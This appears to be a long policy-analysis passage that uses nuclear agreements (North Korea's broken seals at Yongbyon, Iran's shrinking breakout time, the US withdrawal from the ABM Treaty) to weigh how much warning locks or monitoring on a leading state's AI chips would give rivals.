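Ukraine's case differs from a lock on a leading state's AI chips mainly because Russia, which held the launch codes, was stronger than Ukraine. Russia could threaten to attack or to cut off reactor fuel, and the United States, the most powerful country in the world, also wanted the weapons gone. Ukraine had no way to replace its ageing warheads. A leading AI state could repair its chips and build more, and it would be stronger than the key holders. A closer comparison would be missiles in Russia with their launch codes held in Kyiv. Ukraine might have learned in time that Russian engineers were trying to bypass the locks, but it could not credibly have threatened to bomb the silos.

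The Budapest Memorandum is closer to the AI case, because the stronger state made the promise. Russia faced no lock that would slow it down if it broke its word. When it annexed Crimea in 2014, other states could see the breach and knew who was responsible, but their response did not stop Russia from invading the rest of Ukraine in 2022.

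## North Korea, 2002–2006: nuclear seals broken in the open

In December 2002, North Korea cut the seals on its nuclear plants while international inspectors were on the site, nine days after telling them that it might. Other governments knew almost at once what had happened and who had done it, whereas they had been unable to tell whether Ukraine was trying to break the codes on its missiles or only bargaining. Even so, they did not stop North Korea from building a nuclear bomb.

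### Seals on 8,000 fuel rods

The nuclear complex at Yongbyon, about 100 kilometres north of Pyongyang, had a small reactor whose used fuel contained plutonium, and a reprocessing plant that could separate the plutonium for use in weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, began work there in 1992 and soon concluded that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it admitted. In 1994 North Korea unloaded the reactor without letting the inspectors make measurements that could have settled the matter.

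That breach was also open. A visit by former president Jimmy Carter defused the crisis, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze the reactor, the reprocessing plant and related sites. In return, the United States was to arrange new power reactors of a different type and supplies of heavy fuel oil.

The main worry was about 8,000 spent fuel rods, which American and North Korean teams packed into 400 steel canisters in a pool beside the reactor. Inspectors put seals on the pool and on other equipment. The seals could reveal tampering but not prevent it. Fifteen cameras ran around the clock, and two inspectors at a time lived in a guesthouse and could carry out a surprise inspection within an hour.

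The freeze at Yongbyon held for eight years and did some damage that North Korea could not quickly repair. Hecker, a scientist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, toured the site in January 2004 and reported his findings to the US Senate in *Visit to the Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center in North Korea* (Hecker, 2004). His hosts said that a second, larger reactor had been within a year of completion in 1994, but he found its concrete cracked and its steel badly corroded. Without it, North Korea could make only about 6 kilograms of new plutonium a year. Keeping a promise for long enough can therefore lengthen a state's later breakout time, at least if the idle equipment decays.

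### Ten days in December

The freeze began to fail in October 2002, when the United States announced that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme for enriching uranium, another route to a bomb. The consortium that supplied the fuel oil suspended deliveries from December. On 12 December North Korea told the IAEA that it would restart its plants. It asked the agency to remove the seals and cameras, and said it might remove them itself if the agency did not.

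The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002), a report to the agency's governing board, records the breach day by day. On 21 December North Korea cut most of the seals at the reactor. The next day it cut all the seals at the spent fuel pool and disabled the cameras there. By 24 December it had done the same at the reprocessing plant and had cut seals at the plant that made new fuel. On 27 December it told the inspectors to leave, and the last two left on 31 December.

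The IAEA (2002) announced the loss of the seals at the pool the same day. While its inspectors were still there, the agency could also report what North Korea did next. PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Moves Fuel to Reopened Reactor* (2002) says that by 26 December the agency had publicly reported the move of about 1,000 fresh fuel rods to the reactor. The inspectors took the cut seals and the camera tapes with them when they left.

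On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty the following day. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea apparently thought one more day was enough, because it had given notice in 1993 and suspended it one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect.

The seals and the inspectors together worked as a tripwire. North Korea could not restart the plants in secret, and it did not try. Its excuse was that it needed electricity now that oil deliveries had stopped, but it never denied cutting the seals, so nobody had to investigate who was responsible.

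But a cut seal does not show what happens afterwards. Once the inspectors had gone, the IAEA could no longer say where the plutonium was. American satellites detected trucks moving fuel rods at Yongbyon, but Wolfsthal (2003) explained in *Getting Back to Go* that these could have been spent rods going to the reprocessing plant or new ones going to the reactor. A year later Hecker looked into the spent fuel pool and found the rods gone. His hosts showed him a jar of what they said was plutonium metal. It was radioactive and slightly warm, but he could not prove that it was plutonium, let alone when they had made it. He thought the North Koreans had invited his group because they feared that the United States did not believe them.

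### Nine to eleven weeks

How long other states had to respond depends on when North Korea had enough plutonium for a weapon. North Korea told Hecker that it had reprocessed all 50 tonnes of the spent fuel between mid-January and the end of June 2003, in a plant that could handle 375 kilograms a day. He could not confirm this but thought the plant and its staff were capable of it. The fuel held an estimated 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium. The IAEA counts 8 kilograms as enough for a weapon, allowing for losses in manufacture.

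On these figures, North Korea had to process 13 to 16 tonnes of fuel to get its first 8 kilograms of plutonium. If it started on 15 January, this would have taken 36 to 43 days at full capacity, or 44 to 53 days at a steady pace that would finish the whole job at the end of June. It would have had that much plutonium between 20 February and 9 March 2003.

| Date | Event | Days after the first cut seal |
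|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2002 | North Korea announces the restart | −9 |
| 21 December 2002 | It cuts the first seals | 0 |
| 31 December 2002 | The last inspectors leave | 10 |
| Mid-January 2003 | Reprocessing begins, by North Korea's account | About 25 |
| 12 February 2003 | The IAEA's board refers the case to the UN Security Council | 53 |
| 20 February to 9 March 2003 | North Korea has 8 kg of plutonium (calculated) | 61–78 |
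| 9 April 2003 | The Security Council expresses "concern" | 109 |
| End of June 2003 | Reprocessing ends, by North Korea's account | About 191 |
| 9 October 2006 | First nuclear test | 1,388 |
| 14 October 2006 | The Security Council imposes sanctions | 1,393 |

The result fits the IAEA's planning figure of one to three months to turn spent fuel into the metal parts of a bomb if the factories are ready. Both could be somewhat off. North Korea said it had needed three months to install and prepare equipment for making plutonium metal, which may have delayed a finished weapon. But a weapon may need less than 8 kilograms of plutonium. According to the Nautilus Institute, American intelligence experts thought the rods held enough for up to six bombs. By that estimate, one bomb would have taken a sixth of the fuel, and North Korea could have had enough plutonium for it by about 12 February, the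 day the IAEA's board referred the case.

North Korea first tested a nuclear device three years and nearly ten months after it cut the first seal. Not all of that time was useful warning, because the best chance of keeping the plutonium out of its hands had passed by the spring of 2003. How much warning a broken seal gives depends on how much work the state still has to do. When North Korea expelled inspectors again in April 2009, it already had the plutonium, so it was able to test a weapon 40 days after they removed their seals.

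The delay in 2003 came from the chemistry of extracting plutonium from tonnes of radioactive fuel, not from the seals. If AI chips are monitored but not locked, any delay would have to come from the time it takes to train a dangerous system.

### Why other states did not use the warning

North Korea's opponents detected and attributed the breach almost immediately, which left them about two months to decide on a response and make it work. The IAEA's board took up the first seven and a half weeks, calling for cooperation and then referring the matter to the Security Council. By the time the Council expressed concern in April, North Korea may have separated 13 to 19 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for two weapons.

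Force was the surest way to stop the reprocessing. The main argument against it was the danger to Seoul, which lies within range of North Korean artillery near the border. An air strike on Yongbyon might have started a war that killed very large numbers of people in the city, and the seals could not reduce that danger. If the chance that the United States would decide to attack was 10 per cent, for instance, even perfect detection could not raise the chance of stopping North Korea by force above 10 per cent.

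The United States was also preparing to invade Iraq during the weeks when the warning was most useful. Its forces were gathering in the Persian Gulf, and Washington was eager to avoid a second war. The invasion began on 20 March 2003, less than a month after North Korea could have had its first 8 kilograms. North Korea may have chosen its moment with the Iraq war in mind, though the suspension of the oil explains the timing just as well.

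The powers also disagreed on what to do. Russia abstained when the IAEA's board voted to refer the case, China opposed sanctions, and South Korea preferred to keep talking to the North. Each had its own reasons to fear a war or a collapse in a neighboring country, so a response that needed all of them was bound to be slow and mild.

Other states had also used their easiest penalty already. The consortium had stopped oil shipments over the uranium programme before North Korea touched a seal, so nobody could threaten to stop them if North Korea cut the seals. The gain from acting may also have looked smaller than it was. The CIA believed North Korea might already have one or two crude weapons, in which case stopping the reprocessing would have kept its arsenal small but not prevented it from having one.

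The threat of a response seems to have been real to North Korean officials, but not strong enough to stop them. A vice foreign minister asked Hecker's delegation how he could be sure that the United States would not attack once it decided that his country had crossed a "red line". The officials had also seen that the open breach of 1994 led to an offer of reactors and oil.

In September 2005 North Korea promised to give up its nuclear weapons in return for economic and security guarantees. Inspectors came back and resealed the plants in July 2007, nine months after its first nuclear test. The IAEA's *Application des garanties en République populaire démocratique de Corée* (2011) records that they got no access to the plutonium North Korea had separated while they were away. A leading state that broke its locks and later agreed to restore them could likewise keep whatever AI systems it had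 trained in between.

### The uranium programme had no seals

The seals did not cover the programme that set off the crisis. The United States said that at a meeting in early October 2002, North Korean officials had admitted to enriching uranium. North Korea disputed this and gave Hecker's delegation the Korean text of what its official had said. In January 2004 the vice foreign minister told the delegation that his country had no such programme, and no equipment or scientists for one.

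In November 2010 North Korea showed a group that included Hecker a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The hall was in a building of the Yongbyon fuel plant that inspectors had watched until April 2009. North Korea said it started construction that month, right after they left. It could hardly have built so much in 19 months unless it had developed the technology somewhere else first. The IAEA also traced a cylinder of uranium gas found in Libya and thought it very likely that the uranium came from North Korea. If so, North Korea was secretly processing uranium before 2001, while inspectors were living at Yongbyon.

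Outsiders learned within a day that North Korea had cut the seals, but they argued about its uranium enrichment for eight years, from the American accusation in 2002 to the tour of the centrifuge plant in 2010. Even then, the IAEA could not confirm that the centrifuges were running. The seals may have added to this uncertainty by giving North Korea a reason to work at sites that had no seals. A leading state with locks on its registered chips would have the same reason to build an unregistered data centre.

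The uranium dispute also shows how suspicion of hidden activity can destroy an arrangement that is working. North Korea was keeping the freeze at Yongbyon when the United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments over a suspected uranium programme, on evidence that North Korea contested. North Korea then ended the freeze. Similarly, if rivals accused a leading AI state of hiding chips and refused to renew the licences on its known chips, that state might break the locks on all the known chips.

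### What happens when someone trips a wire made of soldiers

Most political science research on whether tripwires bring a response has looked at troops. The strategist Glenn Snyder wrote in 1961 that the purpose of a tripwire force was to draw the country that had sent it into the conflict. It wasn't needed as evidence of an attack, since anyone could see an army crossing the border. The seals at Yongbyon, by contrast, were good evidence of a breach, but breaking them did not draw in any other country the way an attack on its troops would.

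Reiter and Poast, in *The Truth About Tripwires*, doubt that even killing a country's soldiers does much to draw it into war. In October 1941 German submarines attacked two American destroyers and killed 126 Americans. President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation, and naval recruitment fell by 15 per cent. After the United States lost peacekeepers in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993, the public did not demand a wider war, and the government eventually withdrew the troops.

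Their second argument is that an attacker that expects a response may still go ahead if it thinks it can finish before the response arrives. Their best example is Korea. In March 1949 Kim Il Sung asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin asked how many American troops were there, heard that there might be 20,000, and declined. By the spring of 1950 only a few hundred were left, and Stalin agreed on condition that the war was quick, telling Kim that the Americans "should not have time to come to their senses".

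The United States did intervene in 1950, so Stalin was wrong about the response. The case is evidence that a small force may fail to deter an attack even when the attack would bring intervention. Berlin, the usual example of a successful tripwire, is weak evidence on whether tripwires work. Reiter and Poast point out that Soviet archives contain no plan to invade West Berlin, so the garrison there may have had nothing to deter.

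Survey experiments test the public's reaction more directly. In *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea*, Ward and Musgrave asked Americans whether they would support intervening after an attack on another country, telling some that American troops were stationed there and others that none were. In the results that Hot Air reprinted in 2018, support was about 3 percentage points higher with either a few thousand or tens of thousands of troops in the country than with none. An alliance treaty and Security Council approval each added about 5 points. Respondents' expectations about the war's outcome and cost mattered most.

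Ward and Musgrave, who published *The Tripwire Effect* in 2023, warn that the deaths of troops might move the public more than their presence does. Other surveys give this some support. When Michael Tomz told respondents about a president who threatened to expel an invader and then did nothing, they disapproved more strongly if they had read that 20 Americans died in the initial fighting. But according to Reiter and Poast, Musgrave and Ward's wider series of surveys found effects that were small, limited to certain situations or absent.

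### From soldiers to seals

If soldiers' deaths sway the public only a little, a broken seal will probably sway it less. Nobody dies when a state breaks a seal, so there is nobody to avenge, and few voters will have heard of the seal before. The finding about the consequences of acting should also apply to seals. It matches what happened in 2003, when governments considered the danger to Seoul and decided that acting was too risky.

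Other parts of the research apply less well to AI. The surveys asked Americans about defending someone else, but a rival of a leading AI state would be defending itself, which is a much stronger motive. In most countries, the government would also decide before the public had an opinion. But North Korea was far weaker than the states it defied. They could have destroyed Yongbyon in a day if they had been willing to accept the consequences. A leading AI state's rivals might be unable to do the equivalent even if they were willing.

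Stalin's demand for speed is probably the most useful comparison. Reiter and Poast argue that a larger force deters even if it cannot win, because it slows the attacker and gives reinforcements time to arrive. A lock that takes months to break would work the same way, while a seal is more like the few hundred men of 1950. Reiter and Poast add that delay does not deter an attacker who is prepared for a long war, as North Vietnam was. Delay also would not deter a leading state whose rivals had no reinforcements to send.

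## Iran since 2018: an open breach with a measured warning time

Other states had about two months to stop North Korea from extracting plutonium for a bomb, but nobody could calculate that until afterward. With Iran, governments calculated the warning time in advance and built an agreement around it. In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany to limits that would keep it at least a year away from having enough uranium for a bomb.

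The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019. By 2022 American officials thought the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb had shrunk from a year to as little as a week. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked the country again in February 2026. At the start of December 2026 Iran still had no known nuclear weapon, but inspectors could not say where its most highly enriched uranium was.

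### How to calculate breakout time

About 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Fuel for power reactors usually contains less than 5 per cent uranium-235, and a weapon needs about 90 per cent. Centrifuges raise the share by spinning uranium gas so fast that the uranium-235 separates from the slightly heavier uranium-238, which makes up almost all the rest. In Iran's case, breakout time means the time needed to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, about 25 to 27 kilograms. It depends on how enriched the starting material is, how much there is, and how many centrifuges are enriching it.

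Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, estimates that enriching natural uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 units. Iran's first-generation centrifuge, the IR-1, does between 0.75 and 1 unit a year. At the higher rate, 9,000 IR-1s would enrich enough for one bomb in six to seven months.

A country that starts with enriched uranium has already done most of this work. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. At 20 per cent enrichment, only four of the 140 are left. A research article from FPRI (2015), another think tank, quotes the physicists Frank von Hippel and Alex Glaser, who called low-enriched uranium "stored enrichment work". The standard formula for the work is

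*P* V(*x*<sub>P</sub>) + *W* V(*x*<sub>W</sub>) − *F* V(*x*<sub>F</sub>), where V(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln(*x* / (1 − *x*))

Here *F*, *P* and *W* are the masses of the starting material, the product and the waste, and each *x* is the share of uranium-235 in one of them. The table applies the formula to 27 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, except that the work in the first row is the Washington Institute's figure. The times are for 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges each doing one unit of work a year. The 2015 deal allowed Iran to use that many for enrichment.

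| Starting material | Uranium needed | Work left to do | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7%) | About 6,000 kg | 5,000 units | 12 months |
| 3.67% | 900 kg | 1,250 units | 3 months |
| 20% | 150 kg | 250 units | 18 days |
| 60% | 47 kg | 60 units | 4 days |

The last three rows assume that the waste still contains 1, 5 and 20 per cent uranium-235. The times leave out any delay for rearranging the machines.

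The deal also capped enrichment at 3.67 per cent and Iran's stock at 300 kilograms of uranium gas. That much gas contains about 200 kilograms of uranium, less than a quarter of what a bomb would take, so Iran would have had to start mostly from natural uranium. On the Washington Institute's figures for the IR-1, this would have taken roughly 10 to 13 months. Negotiators could trade the limits against each other, as Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) explains, for instance by allowing more material and fewer machines. With the stock held at 300 kilograms, Iran would have needed about 13 times its permitted capacity to break out in four weeks, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?*

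Before the deal, Iran would have needed two to three months to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, according to *Iran's Nuclear Program*, a Congressional Research Service status report for members of Congress. American negotiators had instructions to lengthen this to a year and keep it there for at least a decade. The report quotes Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on President Obama's National Security Council, as saying the aim was to have enough time "to generate an international response". A State Department official said the figure had also helped to explain the deal and win support for it.

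The one-year breakout estimate covered only the time needed to make the uranium for a bomb. *Appendix D*, a guide to these calculations from the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that considers the deal a success, lists what the estimate leaves out. Iran would still have to turn the gas into metal, shape a core, and assemble a working weapon. It would probably want more than one bomb before taking such a risk. American intelligence agencies also thought that Iran, if it decided to build a bomb, would more likely use secret plants than inspected ones. The estimate therefore measured how much warning there would be if Iran openly raced to make the uranium at known sites. The deal relied on inspections and intelligence to detect a secret effort.

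### From twelve months to one week

President Trump announced in May 2018 that the United States was leaving the deal, although Iran was complying with it. A year later Iran began to respond in announced steps. On 8 May 2019 it said that it would let its stock of low-enriched uranium grow. In July it threatened to enrich beyond 3.67 per cent, and IAEA inspectors confirmed that month that it had gone over the limits. JINSA's *If Time Runs Out Again* (2019), from a task force that had opposed the deal, expected the first step to shrink breakout time "steadily and significantly, but not precipitously". In April 2021 Iran began enriching to 60 per cent.

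The estimates below come mostly from the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), which collects official American figures. The 2020 estimate comes from Albright and Burkhard, of an independent institute that models Iran's centrifuges.

| Date | Time to enough uranium for one bomb | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | 2 to 3 months | US officials |
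| Under the deal, from January 2016 | At least 12 months | US officials |
| Late February 2020 | 3.8 months (range 3.1 to 4.6) | Albright and Burkhard |
| March 2022 | As little as 1 week | A State Department official |
| March 2023 | 10 to 15 days | General Mark Milley |
| May 2025 | Probably less than 1 week | Defense Intelligence Agency |

The methods differ, so the longer figure for 2023 does not mean that Iran had slowed down. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* cautions that such estimates often assume the worst case. But the trend is too large for differences in method to explain. Between July 2019 and February 2020, other states' warning time fell by about eight months.

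Iran's steps had the same effect as salami tactics, even though each was visible and everyone knew who had taken it. The deal even set exact limits, such as 300 kilograms for the enriched uranium stockpile and 3.67 per cent for the enrichment level. But crossing a limit did not give Iran a bomb, and Iran could reverse most of its steps and blame them on the American withdrawal. The remaining parties hoped to restore the deal, so they had reason to treat each step as a negotiating move.

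By March 2022 Iran might have needed only a week to make the uranium for a bomb. In 2003 the IAEA's board had taken more than seven weeks to refer North Korea to the Security Council after the first seals were cut at Yongbyon. Yet Iran stayed at about this level for more than three years before anyone attacked. Other states were now relying on the time Iran would need to build the weapon itself, which an American official put at about a year in April 2022 and Milley put at "several months" in 2023. Inspectors could measure how quickly Iran could make the uranium, but intelligence agencies had to guess how long the weapon would take, because that work is easier to hide than a large enrichment plant.

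Going back to the limits would not have restored the whole year. CSIS's *Iran’s Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* explains that Iran could dilute its uranium or ship it out, and remove centrifuges, but would still know how to run better ones. State Department officials agreed that a return to full compliance would give less than a year.

### Fewer cameras, more uranium

In February 2021 Iran also ended the extra monitoring it had accepted under the deal, which included giving inspectors wider access to undeclared sites and telling the IAEA about new plants as soon as it decided to build them. In June 2022 it removed cameras that the agency had installed to monitor the deal. Inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants under an older agreement, but they had lost access to the workshops that made centrifuges. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards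 Agreement* (2026) states that the agency cannot say how many centrifuges Iran has or whether it is still making them.

The loss of the cameras mattered more because Iran's 60 per cent uranium made a small secret plant far more useful. Iran's more advanced centrifuges each do an estimated 3 to 5 units of enrichment work a year, according to a second Washington Institute analysis. If Iran had hidden 200 of them, they would need five to eight years to make enough material for a bomb from natural uranium, but only three to five weeks from uranium at 60 per cent. Iran had built up its stock of this uranium in full view of inspectors.

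Even the uranium count became less certain. By May 2025, according to Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, inspectors could check material Iran had removed from the centrifuges but had to rely on Iran's figures for what was still inside.

### The attacks of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had violated its inspection agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material. The same day, Iran told the agency about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel started bombing Iran that day. The United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the fighting stopped two days later.

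By then Iran had almost 9,900 kilograms of enriched uranium, nearly 50 times what the deal allowed. The IAEA estimated that 440.9 kilograms of it had been enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

American officials gave very different accounts of how close Iran was to a weapon. The head of US Central Command had testified that Iran could make enough uranium for a simple weapon in a week and enough for ten in three weeks. But CBS News reported that an intelligence summary from the day President Trump ordered the strikes put Iran three to eight months from a finished weapon and found no sign that it had decided to build one. An expert quoted by PolitiFact thought that both accounts could be true, because one was about what Iran could do and the other about what it had decided. In an interview, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the question of whether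 Iran's leader had ordered a weapon "irrelevant".

So Israel and the United States attacked Iran for being able to make a bomb quickly, as it had been since 2022, and not for rushing to make one. In Fearon's terms, this was closer to a preventive war than to a punishment for crossing a line, and no particular step by Iran explains its timing.

### Snapback: a penalty arranged ten years ahead

The 2015 negotiators had tried to settle in advance how the world would respond if Iran broke the deal. The Security Council had imposed sanctions on Iran from 2006 and suspended them under the deal. Western governments wanted a way to restore them that Russia or China could not block. Under the agreed procedure, known as snapback, any state still in the deal could formally complain of a serious violation. The sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended, and any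 permanent member could veto that vote and so bring the sanctions back.

Britain, France and Germany started the procedure on 28 August 2025, shortly before their right to do so expired. The sanctions returned a month later, more than six years after Iran first exceeded the limits and three months after the bombing. Snapback made the penalty nearly automatic, but only once a government requested it. It could only restore all the sanctions at once, so using it against an early, small breach would probably have ended the deal and left the Europeans with no comparable threat against a larger breach.

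The threat to restore sanctions may have achieved more than the sanctions themselves. On 9 September, twelve days into the countdown, Iran signed an agreement with the IAEA in Cairo on how inspections would resume. After the sanctions returned, Iran declared the agreement void. It formally ended the agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed another resolution against Iran.

Snapback restored six Security Council resolutions that require Iran to stop all enrichment and let inspectors confirm it. Iran disputes their legitimacy, and inspectors have not been able to check whether it complies, according to *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a joint statement by the UK, France, Germany and the United States. Snapback also added only limited economic pressure, because the United States already had its own heavy sanctions in place.

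Still, snapback got past a veto that would probably have stopped any new sanctions. In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against, which makes the Council unlikely to act, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). A similar referral in 2006 led to several rounds of sanctions. A response the powers agree on while cooperating can thus outlast their cooperation, although someone must still be willing to trigger it early enough.

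### Uranium that inspectors cannot find

The IAEA stopped its inspections when the bombing began and had decided to withdraw all its inspectors by the end of June 2025. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Inspectors later returned to some undamaged sites, but Iran has not let them into the bombed ones. At the IAEA's board meeting in November 2026, the four Western powers complained that the agency had lost track of the highly enriched uranium for a year and a half. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the Bushehr power station.

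The agency believes that about half of the 60 per cent uranium was in tunnels at Isfahan before the attacks. Satellite images show regular traffic at the entrance. Iran's foreign minister said in March 2026 that the country's enriched uranium was under rubble and that Iran had no plan to recover it. Its location is less certain because, according to the CBS report, American intelligence had found that Iranian officials discussed putting canisters of the uranium in the boots of cars and leaving them in public car parks to save them from the bombs.

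The IAEA also does not know exactly where the fourth enrichment plant is or whether it holds any uranium, though diplomats believe it is in the same tunnels, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran argues that the attacks caused the loss of access and that safe visits to the bombed sites are impossible. The Western powers reply that the IAEA sees no technical obstacle to going back.

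The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, starting a second war. The United States agreed a truce with Iran in April and a memorandum in June that was supposed to lead to a nuclear agreement, but the talks had stalled by November. *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that Iran refused to send its enriched uranium abroad and that Trump said the United States did not need a deal. American and Iranian officials both say that Iran has not resumed enrichment, but inspectors cannot confirm it.

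### Whether the warning helped

Supporters of the attacks can argue that the warning worked, because two of the states that watched Iran approach a bomb used force before it had one. They destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. American intelligence agencies estimated that Iran was three to six months from a bomb before the June 2025 strikes and nine months to a year from one afterwards, according to the Miami Herald's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*. Some officials gave much longer estimates. The Pentagon said one to two years, and Israel's atomic energy commission said "many years", according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*. David Albright, the former inspector who co-wrote the 2020 estimate, adds that Israel's killing of nuclear scientists may have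 destroyed practical skills that Iran would need.

Critics answer that the short breakout time helped to cause the attack, and that the attack could achieve nothing lasting. The White House said that Iran's ability to build a bomb within weeks "obviously" made it an imminent threat, although US intelligence agencies saw no sign that Iran had decided to build one. The breakout time had been about a week for three years, so it cannot be the whole cause, but it gave governments that wanted to attack a simple argument for doing so. The intelligence estimates did not change after the second war, partly because the uranium is probably too deep underground for American bombs to reach.

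On the evidence so far, the critics have the better case. The strikes seem to have added three to nine months to the time Iran would need to build a bomb, but they also ended the inspections that would have shown when it started. Suppose that before the attacks Iran needed four months to build a bomb, and inspectors would have noticed the attempt within two weeks. Other states would have had three and a half months to decide and act. If Iran now needed ten months but could work unseen for eight, those states would have two months. There is also no known evidence that Iran had decided to build a bomb in 2025, so nobody can show that the strikes prevented one. But if Albright is right about the lost skills, Iran may be further from a bomb than the estimates suggest.

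Governments might have avoided this choice by acting earlier. In early 2020, when breakout time was still about four months, inspectors had full access under the deal and Iran had no uranium enriched to 60 per cent. An agreement that imposed a modest penalty each time breakout time fell below a set threshold, such as nine months and then six, would have given governments an option besides waiting or starting a war. An agreement on AI chips could set similar thresholds if its members had a comparable measure of warning time for AI.

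Iran is also a favourable case for acting on a warning, because the states that felt threatened were much stronger than Iran and could bomb its plants twice without fear of losing their own cities. The deal provided no remedy for a breach by its strongest member. When the United States left in 2018, Iran could stop complying too, but it could not make the United States return.

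## The United States' withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, 2001–2002

In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave Russia six months' notice that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, and in June 2002 it did. The treaty limited the United States' own weapons, unlike the Iran deal, which it left sixteen years later. Unlike North Korea or Iran, the United States was the strongest state in the world, as a leading AI state might be.

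### Why two nuclear powers agreed not to defend themselves

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1972 to limit defences against long-range nuclear missiles. Each relied on being able to strike back after an attack. If one side could destroy most of the other's missiles on the ground and shoot down the rest in flight, it might think it could start a nuclear war and survive. The other side would then want to build more missiles or fire first in a crisis. A good enough missile defence could therefore help give a state a decisive advantage.

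Russian analysts were still making this argument around 2000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Missile Defense* (2002). They expected Russia's arsenal to shrink to perhaps fewer than 1,500 warheads, and feared that after an American first strike a few hundred interceptors could stop Russia's retaliation. The defence would seriously threaten Russia only if the interceptors became more reliable. If 150 warheads survived and the United States fired two interceptors at each, about 67 warheads would get through at the one-in-three success rate of the three tests before September 2000. At a success rate of four in five, only six would.

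The treaty let each side have 100 interceptors at each of two sites, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. It also banned testing defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers, according to the text in the University of Tokyo's "The World and Japan" Database. New early-warning radars had to be at the edge of the country and face outwards. Igor Sergeyev, a former Russian defence minister, argued that a defence's strength depends mainly on how well its sensors track warheads and tell them from decoys. A state that already had good sensors could add interceptors fairly quickly. By limiting radars as well as interceptors, the treaty kept breakout time long.

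The treaty relied on satellites instead of inspectors to check compliance, and both sides promised not to hide forbidden work from the satellites. It had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its "supreme interests". The departing state had to say what those events were, but it alone judged whether they justified leaving.

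### More than two years of public warnings

Russia could see the withdrawal coming before the formal notice. In 1999 the Clinton administration planned to put 100 interceptors in Alaska to stop perhaps 20 missiles from a country such as North Korea. The plan would have exceeded the treaty's limits, so American officials asked Russia to amend them, and Russia refused. Clinton left the decision to his successor, George W. Bush, who wanted a larger system with parts on land, at sea and in space. In May 2001 Bush said that the United States had to leave the treaty's constraints behind.

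In July the deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, told the Senate that the administration "does not intend to violate" the treaty but would "move beyond it". In this testimony, published as *Wolfowitz Says U.S. Will Move Beyond ABM Treaty* (2001), he predicted that the testing programme would conflict with the treaty within months. He expected officials to spot such conflicts six months ahead, which would leave just enough time to give notice.

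In October the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, said that the Pentagon had held back tests in which a ship's radar would have tracked a long-range missile. In a statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute, he explained that the treaty was ambiguous, so someone might object to the tests, and that "we do not want to get into that debate."

The administration spent most of the year trying to persuade Russia to leave the treaty jointly. Vladimir Putin, Russia's president, said he was willing to modify it but not to abandon it. Bush reportedly telephoned him on 7 December to say an announcement was coming, and gave formal notice of withdrawal on 13 December. The diplomatic note, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, cited the spread of weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles since 1972 as the extraordinary events justifying withdrawal.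 It added that some of those seeking such weapons had recently shown they were prepared to use them against the United States.

Senator Joseph Biden doubted that these threats met the treaty's test for withdrawal. But he told reporters he was not sure the argument could stop the president, according to Boese in *Bush Announces U.S. Intent to Withdraw From ABM Treaty*. Two days before the exit, 31 members of the House of Representatives sued Bush, arguing that he needed the consent of Congress, but the treaty ended on schedule.

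### Why it left in the open

The simplest reason the United States withdrew from the treaty instead of cheating is that withdrawal was legal. A state that can legally leave a treaty in six months gains little from cheating unless it urgently needs to act sooner.

Cheating on a useful scale would also have been hard to hide, because a missile defence needs silos, large radars and repeated flight tests. When senators pressed Wolfowitz at a hearing for possible violations, he named the start of construction at Fort Greely in Alaska and the use of a ship-based radar, the Arms Control Association reported at the time. Satellites can photograph construction in Alaska, but it is harder to tell from outside what a ship's radar is tracking. The United States could therefore have committed a small violation by running the tests Rumsfeld held back, and then denied it.

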